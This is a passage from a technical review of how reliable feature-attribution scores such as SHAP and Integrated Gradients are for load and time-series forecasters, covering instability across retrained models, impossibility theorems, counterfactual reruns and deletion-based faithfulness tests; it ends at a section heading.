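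The 68% is the share of data sets with at least one unstable pair. Caraker and colleagues call the figure conservative because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But chance can also push a stable pair over the threshold. A pair that reverses in 5% of models in the long run has about an 8% chance of exceeding the threshold in a sample of 20. With ten such pairs, if they were independent, at least one would exceed it more than half the time. Large data sets have many pairs, so chance may account for some of the 93%.

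Neural networks were less stable than gradient boosting in the one direct comparison. On the tumour data, with 30 inputs and 435 pairs, 87% of pairs were unstable across 20 small feed-forward networks, compared with 37% for gradient boosting. Kernel SHAP is itself random, so the researchers also ran it 20 times on one fixed network. Only 11% of pairs were then unstable, and 4% with more background data, so most of the variation came from retraining.

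Differences in how the data were split probably inflate the 87%. Each training run had its own split into training and test data, so the scores varied partly because they described different patients. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the split for gradient boosting, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. The figure for neural networks might also fall, but it would have to fall a long way to change the conclusion.

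Their time-series experiment used data that resembles forecasting data, but neither experiment included an LSTM or transformer forecaster. They generated five autocorrelated series, turned them into 30 inputs such as rolling averages, and trained 50 gradient-boosted models. Of the 30 pairs of inputs derived from the same series, 8 (27%) were unstable. The worst pair was a series' raw value and its five-step average, which had a correlation of 0.996 and whose order of importance reversed about half the time. But pairs from the same series reversed less often on average (9%) than pairs from different series (13 to 14%). So most of these reversals may have had more to do with the inputs' similar importance than with their correlation.

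Two other studies measured agreement differently and reached seemingly different results for neural networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found that SHAP rankings from different training runs had an average rank correlation of 0.909 for a feed-forward network and 0.990 for a random forest. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) instead compared the five highest-ranked inputs, dividing the number that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.38 for a feed-forward network, so two lists typically shared two or three of their five inputs. The averages for two kinds of tree ensemble were 0.80 and 0.76.

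At least part of this difference comes from the measures used. The freight study had 47 inputs, most of which barely mattered, and it found that rankings from different models could match closely overall because they matched on the unimportant inputs. Between different kinds of model, the rank correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but the average overlap in the top five was only 0.44. People mostly look at the top of a ranking, so a high correlation over the full list is weak evidence that they can rely on it. This problem would be especially likely for a forecasting model with 336 input cells.

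### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up on ranking every pair. Their method, DASH, works as follows:

1. Train M models with different random seeds, where M is usually 25 or more.
2. Calculate each input's global score in every model and average the scores.
3. For each pair, divide the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the difference divided by √M. If the result is below 1.96, report a tie.

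On artificial data, averaging 25 models cut the rate of reversals between correlated inputs from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model did not change that rate, because the reversals come from differences between models.

Close pairs need far more training runs. Keeping reversals down to 5% takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models. For the two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which gives 120 models. Their order still reversed 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report that it never reversed with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average used the same 50. For averages of 50 newly trained models, the formula predicts reversals about 14% of the time.

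*RoSHAP* (2026) also trains the model repeatedly, each time on resampled data. It estimates the distribution of each input's score and ranks inputs higher if their scores are both large and consistent. This favors stable inputs, a preference a reader may not share. An input whose score varies because a near-copy sometimes replaces it would rank lower, even if the information the two share is essential.

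Scores averaged over training runs can also misdescribe a single model. Suppose half of the runs produce a forecaster that multiplies last hour's load by 0.6, and the other half produce one that multiplies the load from the hour before by 0.6. Averaging gives each load a weight of 0.3, so the two look equally important. This fairly describes what training on these data tends to produce, but it is wrong about the deployed forecaster, which ignores one of the two loads. An operator who needs to know what the deployed model does should use that model's own scores. Averages are better for claims about which inputs are useful in general, as Gao and Sun's replication test is for claims about pairs.

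Most users of Chronos-2 can't retrain it, so neither remedy helps them. Its ranking of the inputs will be the same next week, but only because they will be using the same model. A second model pretrained in the same way might rank the inputs differently.

Scoring correlated inputs as a group takes less work. With loads of 2 and 1.9, the two cells' scores total 1.20 for the forecaster that reads only last hour's load and 1.17 for the one that weights both equally, even though the split between the cells is completely different. Caraker and colleagues also suggest reporting a group's total and describing its members as interchangeable. A forecaster's last three hours of load, for example, could get one score instead of three. That score doesn't show which hour mattered, but for strongly autocorrelated series this was often the least reproducible part of the explanation.

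## What a score says about the model's response to a change

A score can be stable across training runs and still be a poor guide to how the forecast would change if the input changed. Even when temperature is the model's only input, a positive score does not guarantee that warmer weather would raise the forecast, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the forecast ignores temperature, although many users assume both.

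### A U-shaped response to temperature

Electricity demand is often lowest in mild weather, since people heat their homes on cold days and cool them on hot ones. Suppose a forecaster reads only the temperature t, in degrees Celsius, and predicts this many megawatts above the minimum load:

f(t) = 10(t − 15)²

With a single input, a complete method has to give that input the whole difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value therefore agree on every score here:

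| Temperature | Baseline | Score | Change in forecast if 2 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 15 °C | +1,000 | −360 |
| 25 °C | 5 °C | 0 | +440 |
| 10 °C | 25 °C | −750 | −160 |

On the 5 °C day, temperature has a positive score because cold weather needs more power than mild weather, but raising the temperature would lower the forecast. On the 25 °C day, temperature scores zero only because the load happens to be the same at 5 °C. Integrated Gradients adds up negative slopes below 15 °C and positive slopes above it, and they cancel.

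Dividing the score by the input's distance from the baseline can give the wrong sign for the model's response. For the 5 °C day, it gives 1,000/(5 − 15) = −100 megawatts per degree, which has the right sign. For the 10 °C day, it gives −750/(10 − 25) = +50 megawatts per degree, although warming lowers the forecast.

Using a whole year of weather as the baseline doesn't help either. If the year's temperatures have a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 7.5 °C, the average forecast is about 810 megawatts. The score is zero at 6 °C and at 24 °C, where each degree changes the forecast by about 180 megawatts. It is furthest below zero at 15 °C, where the forecast hardly changes with temperature.

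### Why no rule for reading the scores can fix this

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if an attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are, no rule for reading its scores works for every model. This includes rules that apply a threshold or combine several inputs' scores.

They treat the problem as a hypothesis test about counterfactual model behaviour, which means what the model would output if an input took other values near its actual one. For temperature, the null hypothesis might be that the forecast is the same anywhere within 2 °C of today's temperature, and the alternative that it varies substantially. The user looks at the scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two probabilities describe how well the user's rule works:

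- **Specificity** is the probability of not rejecting when the forecast really is flat.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability of rejecting when the forecast really does vary.

The user doesn't know which model produced the scores, so each probability refers to the model on which the rule does worst. Somebody who ignores the scores and rejects 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The theorem states that every rule based on the scores satisfies

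specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two can never add up to more than the 1.0 that guessing achieves.

Four small forecasters are enough to show how the proof works. Today's temperature is 24 °C, the baseline is 10 °C, and straight lines join the forecasts in the table:

| Forecaster | 10 °C | 22 °C | 24 °C | 26 °C | Score | Response to +2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat throughout | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
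| Dips, then climbs | 800 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 0 | +400 |
| Rises, then levels off | 300 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 500 | 0 |
| Rises slowly, then fast | 300 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 500 | +400 |

Suppose a rule rejects with probability r when the score is 0. Its specificity can be at most 1 − r because of the forecaster that is flat throughout, and its sensitivity can be at most r because of the one that dips and then climbs. Specificity and sensitivity therefore sum to at most 1 for any r. Knowing today's forecast wouldn't help, since all four models predict 800.

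Scores of 0 and 500 are only examples. Changing a model's forecast at 10 °C can give it any score without affecting its forecasts between 22 and 26 °C. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs. If we add the same function of the other inputs to two of these forecasters, a linear method still scores temperature from the temperature part alone, so the two models receive identical scores for every input.

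The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions like these, which is true of ordinary ReLU networks. It also assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of temperatures in question, because otherwise a change far from the input would not affect the score. With a baseline of 22 °C, for example, the two forecasters that are flat near 24 °C would score 0 and the other two would score 400.

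### Trained networks, and what gradients can do

A worst case over all possible models might never arise in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, including wine quality ratings and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They calculated SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various inputs and compared them with how the networks responded when those inputs changed. They tested whether the scores could show if the output rose or fell with an input, and if it was flat or varied.

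In both tasks, the scores' sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing would give. Their accuracy sometimes exceeded 50%, but so did that of guessing, because one answer was more common than the other. If the output rises in 80% of cases, always answering "rises" is right 80% of the time.

For users of these methods, this failure is more worrying than the theorem, because nobody designed the trained networks to make the scores fail. But wine ratings and photographs are very different from windows of electricity load, so it is uncertain how often a forecasting model's scores would fail this way.

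Bilodeau and colleagues also found that plain gradients can do better when the change in question is small. Gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they depend only on the model's behaviour right at the input. No alteration far away can affect them. For the U-shaped forecaster at 24 °C, the gradient is 180 megawatts per degree, which predicts a rise of 360 for two degrees. The actual rise is 400. For a change of h degrees, the error is at most

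½ · (largest second derivative) · h²

which here is ½ × 20 × 4 = 40. The error grows with the square of the change, so at 5 °C the gradient predicts a fall of 4,000 megawatts for a warming of 20 degrees, when the forecast would end up exactly where it started.

The bound is useful only if we know how sharply the model can curve. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach the same condition with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex class than those consistent with the prediction alone. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees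 but not for decision trees in general.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. "Meaningless" seems too strong for a forecasting model tested for years, because its accuracy already rules out many of the functions in their proofs. In that case, though, much of the information comes from the testing rather than the score.

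### Where the scores do describe the response

Neither theorem implies that every attribution is misleading. For a linear model, dividing the score by the input's signed difference from the baseline gives the coefficient, which predicts the response to a change of any size. But the sign of the score alone doesn't show whether increasing the input raises or lowers the forecast. If each degree of warming lowers a linear forecast by 50 megawatts, temperature has a score of +300 megawatts on a day 6 °C colder than the baseline.

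If the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, a year of scores shows how it responds to a change in an input, though a single score is ambiguous. Each input's score is its curve minus a constant. Plotted against temperature, the U-shaped forecaster's temperature scores trace the model's parabola, shifted down by 810 megawatts. The score rises from 0 at 24 °C to 400 megawatts at 26 °C, and the forecast rises by the same 400 megawatts.

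In a plot of this kind for solar irradiance, the daytime scores fall almost linearly as irradiance increases from one day to the next. Hertel and colleagues take the slope as a direct measure of how much the predicted load changes per unit of irradiance. This would be right for a model without interactions, but Chronos-2 may well have some, and temperature and past load also differed between the days plotted. The slope is a reasonable estimate, which one could check by changing the irradiance and rerunning the model.

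### A score of zero on every real day

It might seem that a score of zero on every day of the year would at least prove that the model ignores an input. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that it doesn't. Their example has two inputs whose values lie on a ring. A smaller version, with a temperature band and a season flag, is possible to check by hand. The table gives the forecast relative to average load, and the combinations in brackets never occur:

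| | Cold | Cool | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | +100 | −100 | (+300) | (−300) |
| Summer | (−300) | (+300) | −100 | +100 |

The four temperature bands are equally common. On real days, the forecast follows temperature in the familiar U shape, and the season alone gives no information about the forecast, since each season has one band at +100 and one at −100.

With marginal masking, the Shapley value of temperature on a cold winter day is zero. When both inputs are masked, the average forecast is 0. Unmasking temperature first changes it to the average of the cold column, −100. If the season is unmasked first, the average forecast is that of the winter row, 0, and unmasking temperature then changes it to +100. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −100 and +100. Temperature's value is also zero on every other real day, so the season flag receives all the attribution.

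The bracketed combinations cause this, although no real day contains them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores and averaging their absolute values. In this example, shuffling produces combinations such as cold summer days, on which temperature has a score of −200, and temperature's average absolute score rises from 0 to 100. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that an input with a small average on the shuffled data has little effect on the model, so one can safely discard it.

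The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, even when its Shapley value estimates are inaccurate. But shuffling a forecaster's input cells destroys the autocorrelation between lags, so the averages are taken mostly over windows that never occur. They are suitable for deciding whether to drop an input, but less suitable for ranking the inputs that remain.

### Changing the input and running the model

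The direct way to find out how a forecast responds to warmer weather is to make the weather warmer in the input and run the model again. A test of a two-degree rise might go as follows:

1. Record the forecast for the original window.
2. Raise the temperature by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 °C, leaving everything else alone, and record the forecast each time.
3. Subtract the original forecast, separately for each predicted hour.
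4. Repeat for other windows, such as working days and days off in each season.

In the toy load forecaster, 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5cd, raising the temperature deviation c from 2 to 4 degrees raises the forecast from 2.5 to 3.5 on a working day and leaves it at 1.5 on a day off. Extrapolating linearly from temperature's Shapley value of 0.5 at 2 degrees would give a rise of only 0.5 on the working day.

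The intermediate steps justify the extra runs. Starting from 14 °C, the U-shaped forecaster gives 10, 2.5, 0, 2.5 and 10 megawatts, so comparing only the endpoints would suggest that temperature has no effect. The faster the forecast can change, the smaller the steps need to be. If it never changes by more than 200 megawatts per degree, half-degree steps put every temperature in the range within a quarter of a degree of a recorded one, so the forecast at any temperature is within 50 megawatts of the nearest recorded value. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for a test of whether the output is flat. The test never gives a false positive, and its chance of missing a real effect shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

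Rerunning the model with different input values also takes less time than computing an attribution. Hertel and colleagues measured 65.6 milliseconds per forecast for Chronos-2 and 5.5 seconds for TabPFN-TS, so five runs take about a third of a second and 28 seconds, respectively. Their Shapley calculations took 5 seconds and 6 minutes. The time advantage disappears when many inputs change together, since even three covariates at five levels each require 125 runs.

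To test how a model responds to a change, the user has to decide exactly which inputs to change, a choice that an attribution method partly hides. Hertel and colleagues found that below 15 °C both models respond to the difference between a day's temperature and the previous day's. Raising only tomorrow's temperature by two degrees increases that difference, while raising today's by the same amount as well leaves it unchanged, so the two tests could give quite different results. Raising temperature without raising irradiance may also produce an unrealistic combination. Any such test measures the forecasting model's response, which may differ from the grid's.

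### Questioning Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS

Direct tests can also show whether a forecaster picks up a relationship that the tester knows exactly. In *Investigating Simple Target-Covariate Relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) gave both models covariates that determined the target through a simple formula, along with the covariates' future values.

In the easiest test, the covariate was the target itself, so the model only had to copy it. Another test used a target that combined three real series, as the square root of road traffic plus electricity use minus the square of solar power. The table shows mean squared errors, scaled by the variation in the history, for forecasts of 24 hours from 168 hours of history:

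| Test | Chronos-2 alone | Chronos-2 with covariates | TabPFN-TS alone | TabPFN-TS with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, electricity | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.042 |
| Copy, solar | 0.127 | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Copy, traffic | 0.193 | 0.056 | 0.401 | 0.003 |
| Combine three series | 0.186 | 0.200 | 0.361 | 0.001 |

TabPFN-TS was less accurate without covariates but copied them better in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and window length. Neither model copied well from only 24 hours of history; on traffic, for example, their errors were still above 1.

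The models differ more in the test with three series. Although the covariates completely determined the target, including them made Chronos-2's forecasts 1 to 7% worse at all four window lengths. Since the errors changed, the covariates were affecting the forecasts, and an attribution method would probably have given them nonzero scores. A user might have taken those scores as evidence that the model had learned how the covariates determine the target.

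Berthelier and colleagues also tested artificial series with the target 5 + 10X + 20Y², which is U-shaped in Y. TabPFN-TS did better than Chronos-2 in most settings, especially over short horizons. When they added a term that carried over part of the target's previous value, Chronos-2's relative performance improved as that part grew from 0 to 80%. Chronos-2 seems stronger on temporal patterns, while TabPFN-TS is better at working out formulas.

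These results are compatible with good performance on benchmarks, because a model can outperform others there without recovering the formula behind any one series. *Chronos-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports a particularly large lead over earlier foundation models on tasks with covariates. Hertel and colleagues also found that covariates made the model's load forecasts much more accurate.

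The timing of a covariate matters too. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Chronos-2 a covariate that ran 48 steps ahead of the target, so its latest 48 values were exactly the 48 values to predict. On random walks, this reduced the model's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error from repeating the last value. When they supplied the same information as a future covariate with no lag, the forecast was nearly perfect.

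They found a milder version of this on the Delaware River, where water levels at a downstream gauge follow those at a gauge 100 miles upstream by about 14 hours. Adding the upstream gauge cut DLinear's error by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69, and Chronos-2's by 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. The two models ended up almost equally accurate, though DLinear had the advantage of training on the river's data. But Chronos-2 relied mostly on the target's own history, so its forecast would probably respond too little to a flood wave that had passed only the upstream gauge. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on artificial series with leading covariates reduced its error on them by 17 to 24%, depending on the measure, which suggests that the network's design is not the only obstacle.

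A forecaster's response to a change also depends on what its history contains. In simulations by Ashok and colleagues, Chronos-2's skill at predicting the effect of covariate values outside the past range rose from 6% to 35% as the history included more earlier changes. Each covariate in those simulations pushed the target in only one direction, so a U-shaped response would presumably be harder to extrapolate.

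## Tests of whether an attribution is faithful to the model

An attribution is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. Rerunning a forecaster with one input changed shows how it responds to that change, but not whether a table of 336 scores describes the model correctly. Researchers test faithfulness by comparing the scores with an exact answer, planting a signal in artificial data, scrambling the network's weights, or masking the highest-scoring inputs to see how far the forecast moves. Each test measures agreement differently, so an attribution can pass one and fail another.

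### Comparing scores with an exact answer

Nobody can work out exact scores for a large LSTM by hand, but for DLinear it is easy. Take a miniature version with two input cells, x₁ and the newer x₂. The trend m is their average, and the forecast is

0.8m + 0.4(x₂ − m) = 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂

Suppose x₁ is 1, x₂ is 2 and both baselines are 0. Restoring x₂ to a masked window adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the forecast, whether or not x₁ is already there, so its Shapley value is 1.2. For x₁ it is 0.2. With the forecast as payoff, a DLinear cell's Shapley value is therefore its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, as for any linear model:

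φ = β(x − x′)

Zhao and colleagues used this formula to check the estimator in TempShap, which restores cells in random order. On DLinear models for weather, oil temperature and exchange rates, the estimated scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact scores and ranked the cells in the same order. Another estimator, which uses only small groups of related cells, had correlations of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.87, so the check can detect an error.

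This check is easy to pass, though, because a single random order already gives the exact answer for a linear model. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients would also pass, although they disagree with each other on many other models. Passing shows that the software calculates what it should on a linear model, but it is little evidence of accuracy on an LSTM.

For a nonlinear model, one can shrink the problem until every subset of inputs can be evaluated, which gives exact values to compare against. Zhao and colleagues did this with 12 cells, which have 4,096 subsets. TempShap put roughly 95% of the pairs of cells in the right order, and the other estimator about 78%. Most cells had scores near zero, so many of the mistakes probably didn't matter. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the baseline suits the user's question, because the exact values also depend on the baseline.

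### Planting a signal

In a planted-signal test, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data and so knows the right answer. TempShap located its planted signals to within one lag. But such a test checks the model and the attribution method together. If the signal is in hours 8 to 10 and the method highlights hour 11, the method may be wrong, or the model may really be using hour 11. Using data without autocorrelation makes the second explanation unlikely, because hour 11 then contains no information about its neighbours, but such data are less like real load data.

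Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) argue in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* that a good model may need only a fraction of the planted time steps, so a method that correctly highlighted just that fraction would get a poor score. Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) is software that plants patterns in artificial series for classifiers and records their positions. It makes studies easier to compare, but a model may still use only part of a planted pattern.

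### Explaining a stand-in for the forecaster

Some forecasting systems combine so many kinds of model that researchers calculate attributions for a surrogate instead. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce the system's forecasts.

Attribution scores computed on a surrogate can only be as good as the surrogate's match to the forecaster. Suppose the two models' outputs differ by at most 10 megawatts on every masked window in a Shapley calculation. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, each off by at most 10, so no score can be off by more than 20. However, people usually measure the match on real windows, not masked ones. Suppose a forecaster puts a weight of 0.6 on the last hour's load, and its surrogate puts 0.3 on each of the last two hours. They nearly agree on real windows, where consecutive loads are similar. But if the last hour is masked to zero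 and the hour before has a load of 9.9, the forecaster predicts 0 and the surrogate predicts 2.97. Shapley values computed on the surrogate would give about half the credit to the earlier hour, which the forecaster never uses.

Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, tested a surrogate on Walmart sales. The forecaster was an ensemble built with AutoGluon, a tool that combines different kinds of forecasting models. The surrogate was a set of decision trees trained on the ensemble's forecasts for 70 store departments, with inputs such as the calendar, a few lags and rolling averages. Zhao and Ma then ran a feature-injection test, which is a planted-signal test on real data:

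1. Add a price column to the data, and raise or lower demand by a known amount according to the price.
2. Retrain the surrogate on the altered data.
3. Compare the SHAP values for price with the known effects.

The correlation was 0.961. This is good evidence that SHAP can recover a simple effect from the surrogate, but weak evidence about the ensemble. The surrogate learned the price effect from the altered data, so it could have passed even if the ensemble ignored prices. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores are the right size, since SHAP values half as large as the true effects could still have a correlation of 1 with them. Zhao and Ma warn against assuming the result holds for the other inputs or for interactions.

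Zhao and Ma also found that the surrogate matched the ensemble less well on series with weak regular cycles. By their measure, 94% of the store-department series were more predictable than noise, but only 16% of the 3,049 individual products were. A shop that wanted explanations for single products would therefore be relying on the surrogate where it is likely to match the ensemble least well. As an optional step, Zhao and Ma rescale the scores so that they add up to the ensemble's forecast, but this doesn't correct how the total is divided among the inputs. They say the rescaling has no theoretical support.

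*NVExplain* (2026) found a similar pattern with deep forecasters. Its surrogate-based explanations did well on data from an electricity transformer but worse on exchange rates, influenza and weather, apparently because the surrogates approximated the forecasters less closely on those datasets.

### Scrambling the weights

Sanity checks test a minimum requirement, that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. The usual check replaces the trained weights with random ones and recalculates the attribution scores. If the scores hardly change, they don't describe what the network learned.

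For example, a method might score each hour by how far its load is from average. On a load curve, it would highlight the morning and evening peaks, which many engineers would find convincing. Scrambling the model's weights would leave the scores unchanged, showing that they don't depend on what the model learned. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey that covers image classifiers, reports attribution methods that depended neither on what the model had learned nor on how the training examples related to their labels.

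Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A method that gave every input the right score with the wrong sign would pass, since its scores would change with the weights. A reasonable method can also look suspicious if the comparison is careless. Because gradient times input scales with the input, a large spike in the load may get a large score under almost any weights. It therefore helps to compare the signs and the full ranking, rather than just looking at two heat maps.

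### Masking the highest scores first

A deletion test masks the inputs one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the forecast after each step. If the ranking is good, the forecast should change quickly. An insertion test starts from a fully masked window and restores the inputs in the same order. Both tests are common because they can be run on real data without knowing which inputs the model actually relies on.

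The toy load forecaster, f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5cd, predicts 2.5 before any masking. The table shows the forecast after each deletion, with zero as the baseline:

| Order of deletion | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value: a, c, d, b | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Gradient: d, a, c, b | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Best possible: a, c, b, d | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
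| Lowest Shapley value first: b, d, c, a | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.15 |

The Shapley order does better than the gradient order, but it isn't the best. Once the temperature deviation c has been deleted, deleting the working-day flag d changes nothing, so deleting b before d brings the forecast down faster, even though b has a lower Shapley value. A deletion test gives the best result to the order that brings the forecast down fastest, and correct attributions need not produce that order. The test also uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten would give the same result.

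A measure called infidelity does use the sizes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines it as

average over I of [ Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

where I is the amount subtracted from each input and φᵢ is a score per unit of input. It compares the change that the scores predict with the actual change. The best possible scores depend on which changes the tester chooses. If the test removes temperature or the flag, one at a time, the best contribution for each is 1.0. If it also removes both together equally often, the best is two thirds each. The model is the same in both cases.

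### Deletion tests on forecasters

Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted deletion tests from classifiers to forecasters. They proposed two scores. One is the average change in the forecast while the ten highest-scoring cells are masked. The other is the share of cells one has to mask before the forecast moves by 10%. Masked cells received random values from the same series. These are the results for an LSTM that predicted household electricity use, starting with the cells that raised the forecast most:

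| Ranking | Average change, top ten cells (higher is better) | Cells needed for a 10% change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 52.3% |
| Occlusion with the series mean | 0.086 | 13.0% |
| SHAP | 0.114 | 14.1% |

SHAP does better on one score and occlusion on the other, and the same happened with an LSTM for drugstore sales. The window had about 1,000 cells, so the top ten made up only 1% of it, whereas a 10% change required masking more than a hundred. SHAP seems to have been better at picking the few most important cells but slightly worse further down the ranking. Ozyegen and colleagues sensibly conclude that the choice of score should depend on the purpose, but this means neither score shows which method is more faithful.

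*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* compared its attribution ranking only with a random one. Across 30 grocery series, the average gap between the two curves was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, both statistically significant. The paper presents this as proof that the attributions reflect genuine model behaviour. But a random ranking is a weak baseline, because a rule that always put the latest days first might well beat it without using any information from the model.

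The gaps also varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If they were roughly normally distributed, random order did better than the attribution in nearly one series in five for deletion and about one in four for insertion. The test apparently ranked single days by SHAP scores, since the results depend on a random SHAP background sample. The paper's main method instead reveals whole groups of inputs in a fixed order and records each change in the forecast. The credit it gives an interaction therefore depends on the order, a choice the deletion test did not examine.

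Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, ran a larger comparison on five forecasters, including DLinear, a transformer and a model built on a language model. The task was to predict electricity use or road traffic for the next 24 hours from the last 96. Their method has three steps:

1. Mask all the series at one time step and measure how much the forecast changes.
2. Mask a single cell at that time step and measure the change again.
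3. Multiply the two changes to get the cell's score.

Two tests compared WinTSR with ten other methods. Comprehensiveness is the change in the forecast after masking the cells ranked in the top 5 to 15% by attribution, and should be large. Sufficiency is the change after masking all the other cells, and should be small. WinTSR had the best average rank, 1.4 on both data sets. Simple occlusion came second, with 2.6 on one and 2.8 on the other.

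This supports using WinTSR to rank cells, but its scores are not contributions. If only one series matters, the two changes are the same, so the score is proportional to the square of the cell's effect, and a cell with half the effect gets a quarter of the score. The tests can't detect this because they use only the order of the scores. They also masked cells with random values from a normal distribution, as WinTSR does, so WinTSR's success may not carry over to other kinds of masking.

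Integrated Gradients had the most puzzling result. For the transformer on electricity data, it was the best of the eleven methods on comprehensiveness, at 16.1, and the worst on sufficiency, at 24.8. Signed scores could explain this even if the attributions are correct. The earlier forecaster, with weights of 1.0 and −0.8 on the last two loads, predicts 2.08 from loads of 10 and 9.9. A signed ranking puts the last hour first, and masking that hour moves the forecast by 10, which is excellent for comprehensiveness. But keeping only that hour gives a forecast of 10, which is 7.92 too high, because the load that offset it is masked.

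Dynamask came last on both data sets, although *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* counts it among the most promising methods. That paper tested whether a method ignores inputs that don't affect the forecast on realistic data, which is a different requirement from changing the forecast quickly.

### A different mask, a different winner

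Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much the mask matters. They trained three kinds of forecaster on three data sets, three times each, which makes 27 runs. For each run they ranked the cells on 24 windows, deleted them in steps of 10% on 24 other windows, and measured the squared error. Performance U is 1 for the full window and 0 for a fully masked one, and the deletion score is

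S = Σⱼ 0.8^(j−1) · (Uⱼ₋₁ − Uⱼ)

where j counts the steps. Early losses therefore count more than late ones. An immediate drop from 1 to 0 scores 1.

They scored the same rankings twice, once replacing deleted cells with the training mean and once with values imputed from the remaining cells:

| Ranking | Median S, mean | Wins over PAX-TS, mean | Median S, imputed | Wins over PAX-TS, imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
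| TempShap, signed | 0.931 | 24 of 27 | 0.097 | 3 of 27 |
| TempShap, absolute values | 0.901 | 16 of 27 | 0.269 | 17 of 27 |
| Masking one cell at a time | 0.892 | 10 of 27 | 0.216 | 11 of 27 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | – | 0.212 | – |

The signed TempShap ranking also beat one-at-a-time masking in 26 of 27 runs with mean masking, but in only 11 with imputation. The models, rankings and windows were the same in both tests, so the reversal must come from how the tests filled in deleted cells.

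Part of the reason is that imputation restores much of the information that deletion removes. For the forecaster that multiplies the last hour's load of 2 by 0.6, mean masking lowers the forecast from 1.20 to 0, but imputing a value based on the previous hour lowers it only to 1.08. Mean masking therefore tests how strongly the model relies on a cell, while imputation tests how much the cell adds to the information in its neighbours.

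The signs of the attributions also affect S, because a signed ranking first deletes the cells that reduced the error and leaves the ones that increased it. Midway through the test, the forecast can be worse than with no information, which pushes S above 1. For DLinear on the weather data, S averaged 1.95 for TempShap and 0.81 for PAX-TS. TempShap's score shows that the ranking can separate helpful from harmful cells, but the score comes from windows in which the helpful hours are flat and the harmful ones are intact. PAX-TS was also at a disadvantage because it measures how far a cell moves the forecast, while the test measures error.

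The mean masking in TempShap's own scores can't fully explain why it did best on the first test, because one-at-a-time masking also uses the mean, yet it did better than signed TempShap under imputation. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause open.

Imputation was poor on ETTh1, the oil temperature data, so part of the second test used bad replacements, but this does not explain the reversal. Without ETTh1, signed TempShap still beat one-at-a-time masking in only 5 of 18 runs and PAX-TS in at most 3. The absolute-value ranking beat PAX-TS in 16 of 18.

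The result with mean masking is relevant to an engineer who wants to know which sensor readings would affect the model most if a system replaced them with averages. It does not show that TempShap is more faithful in general.

### Deletion scores and planted signals often disagree

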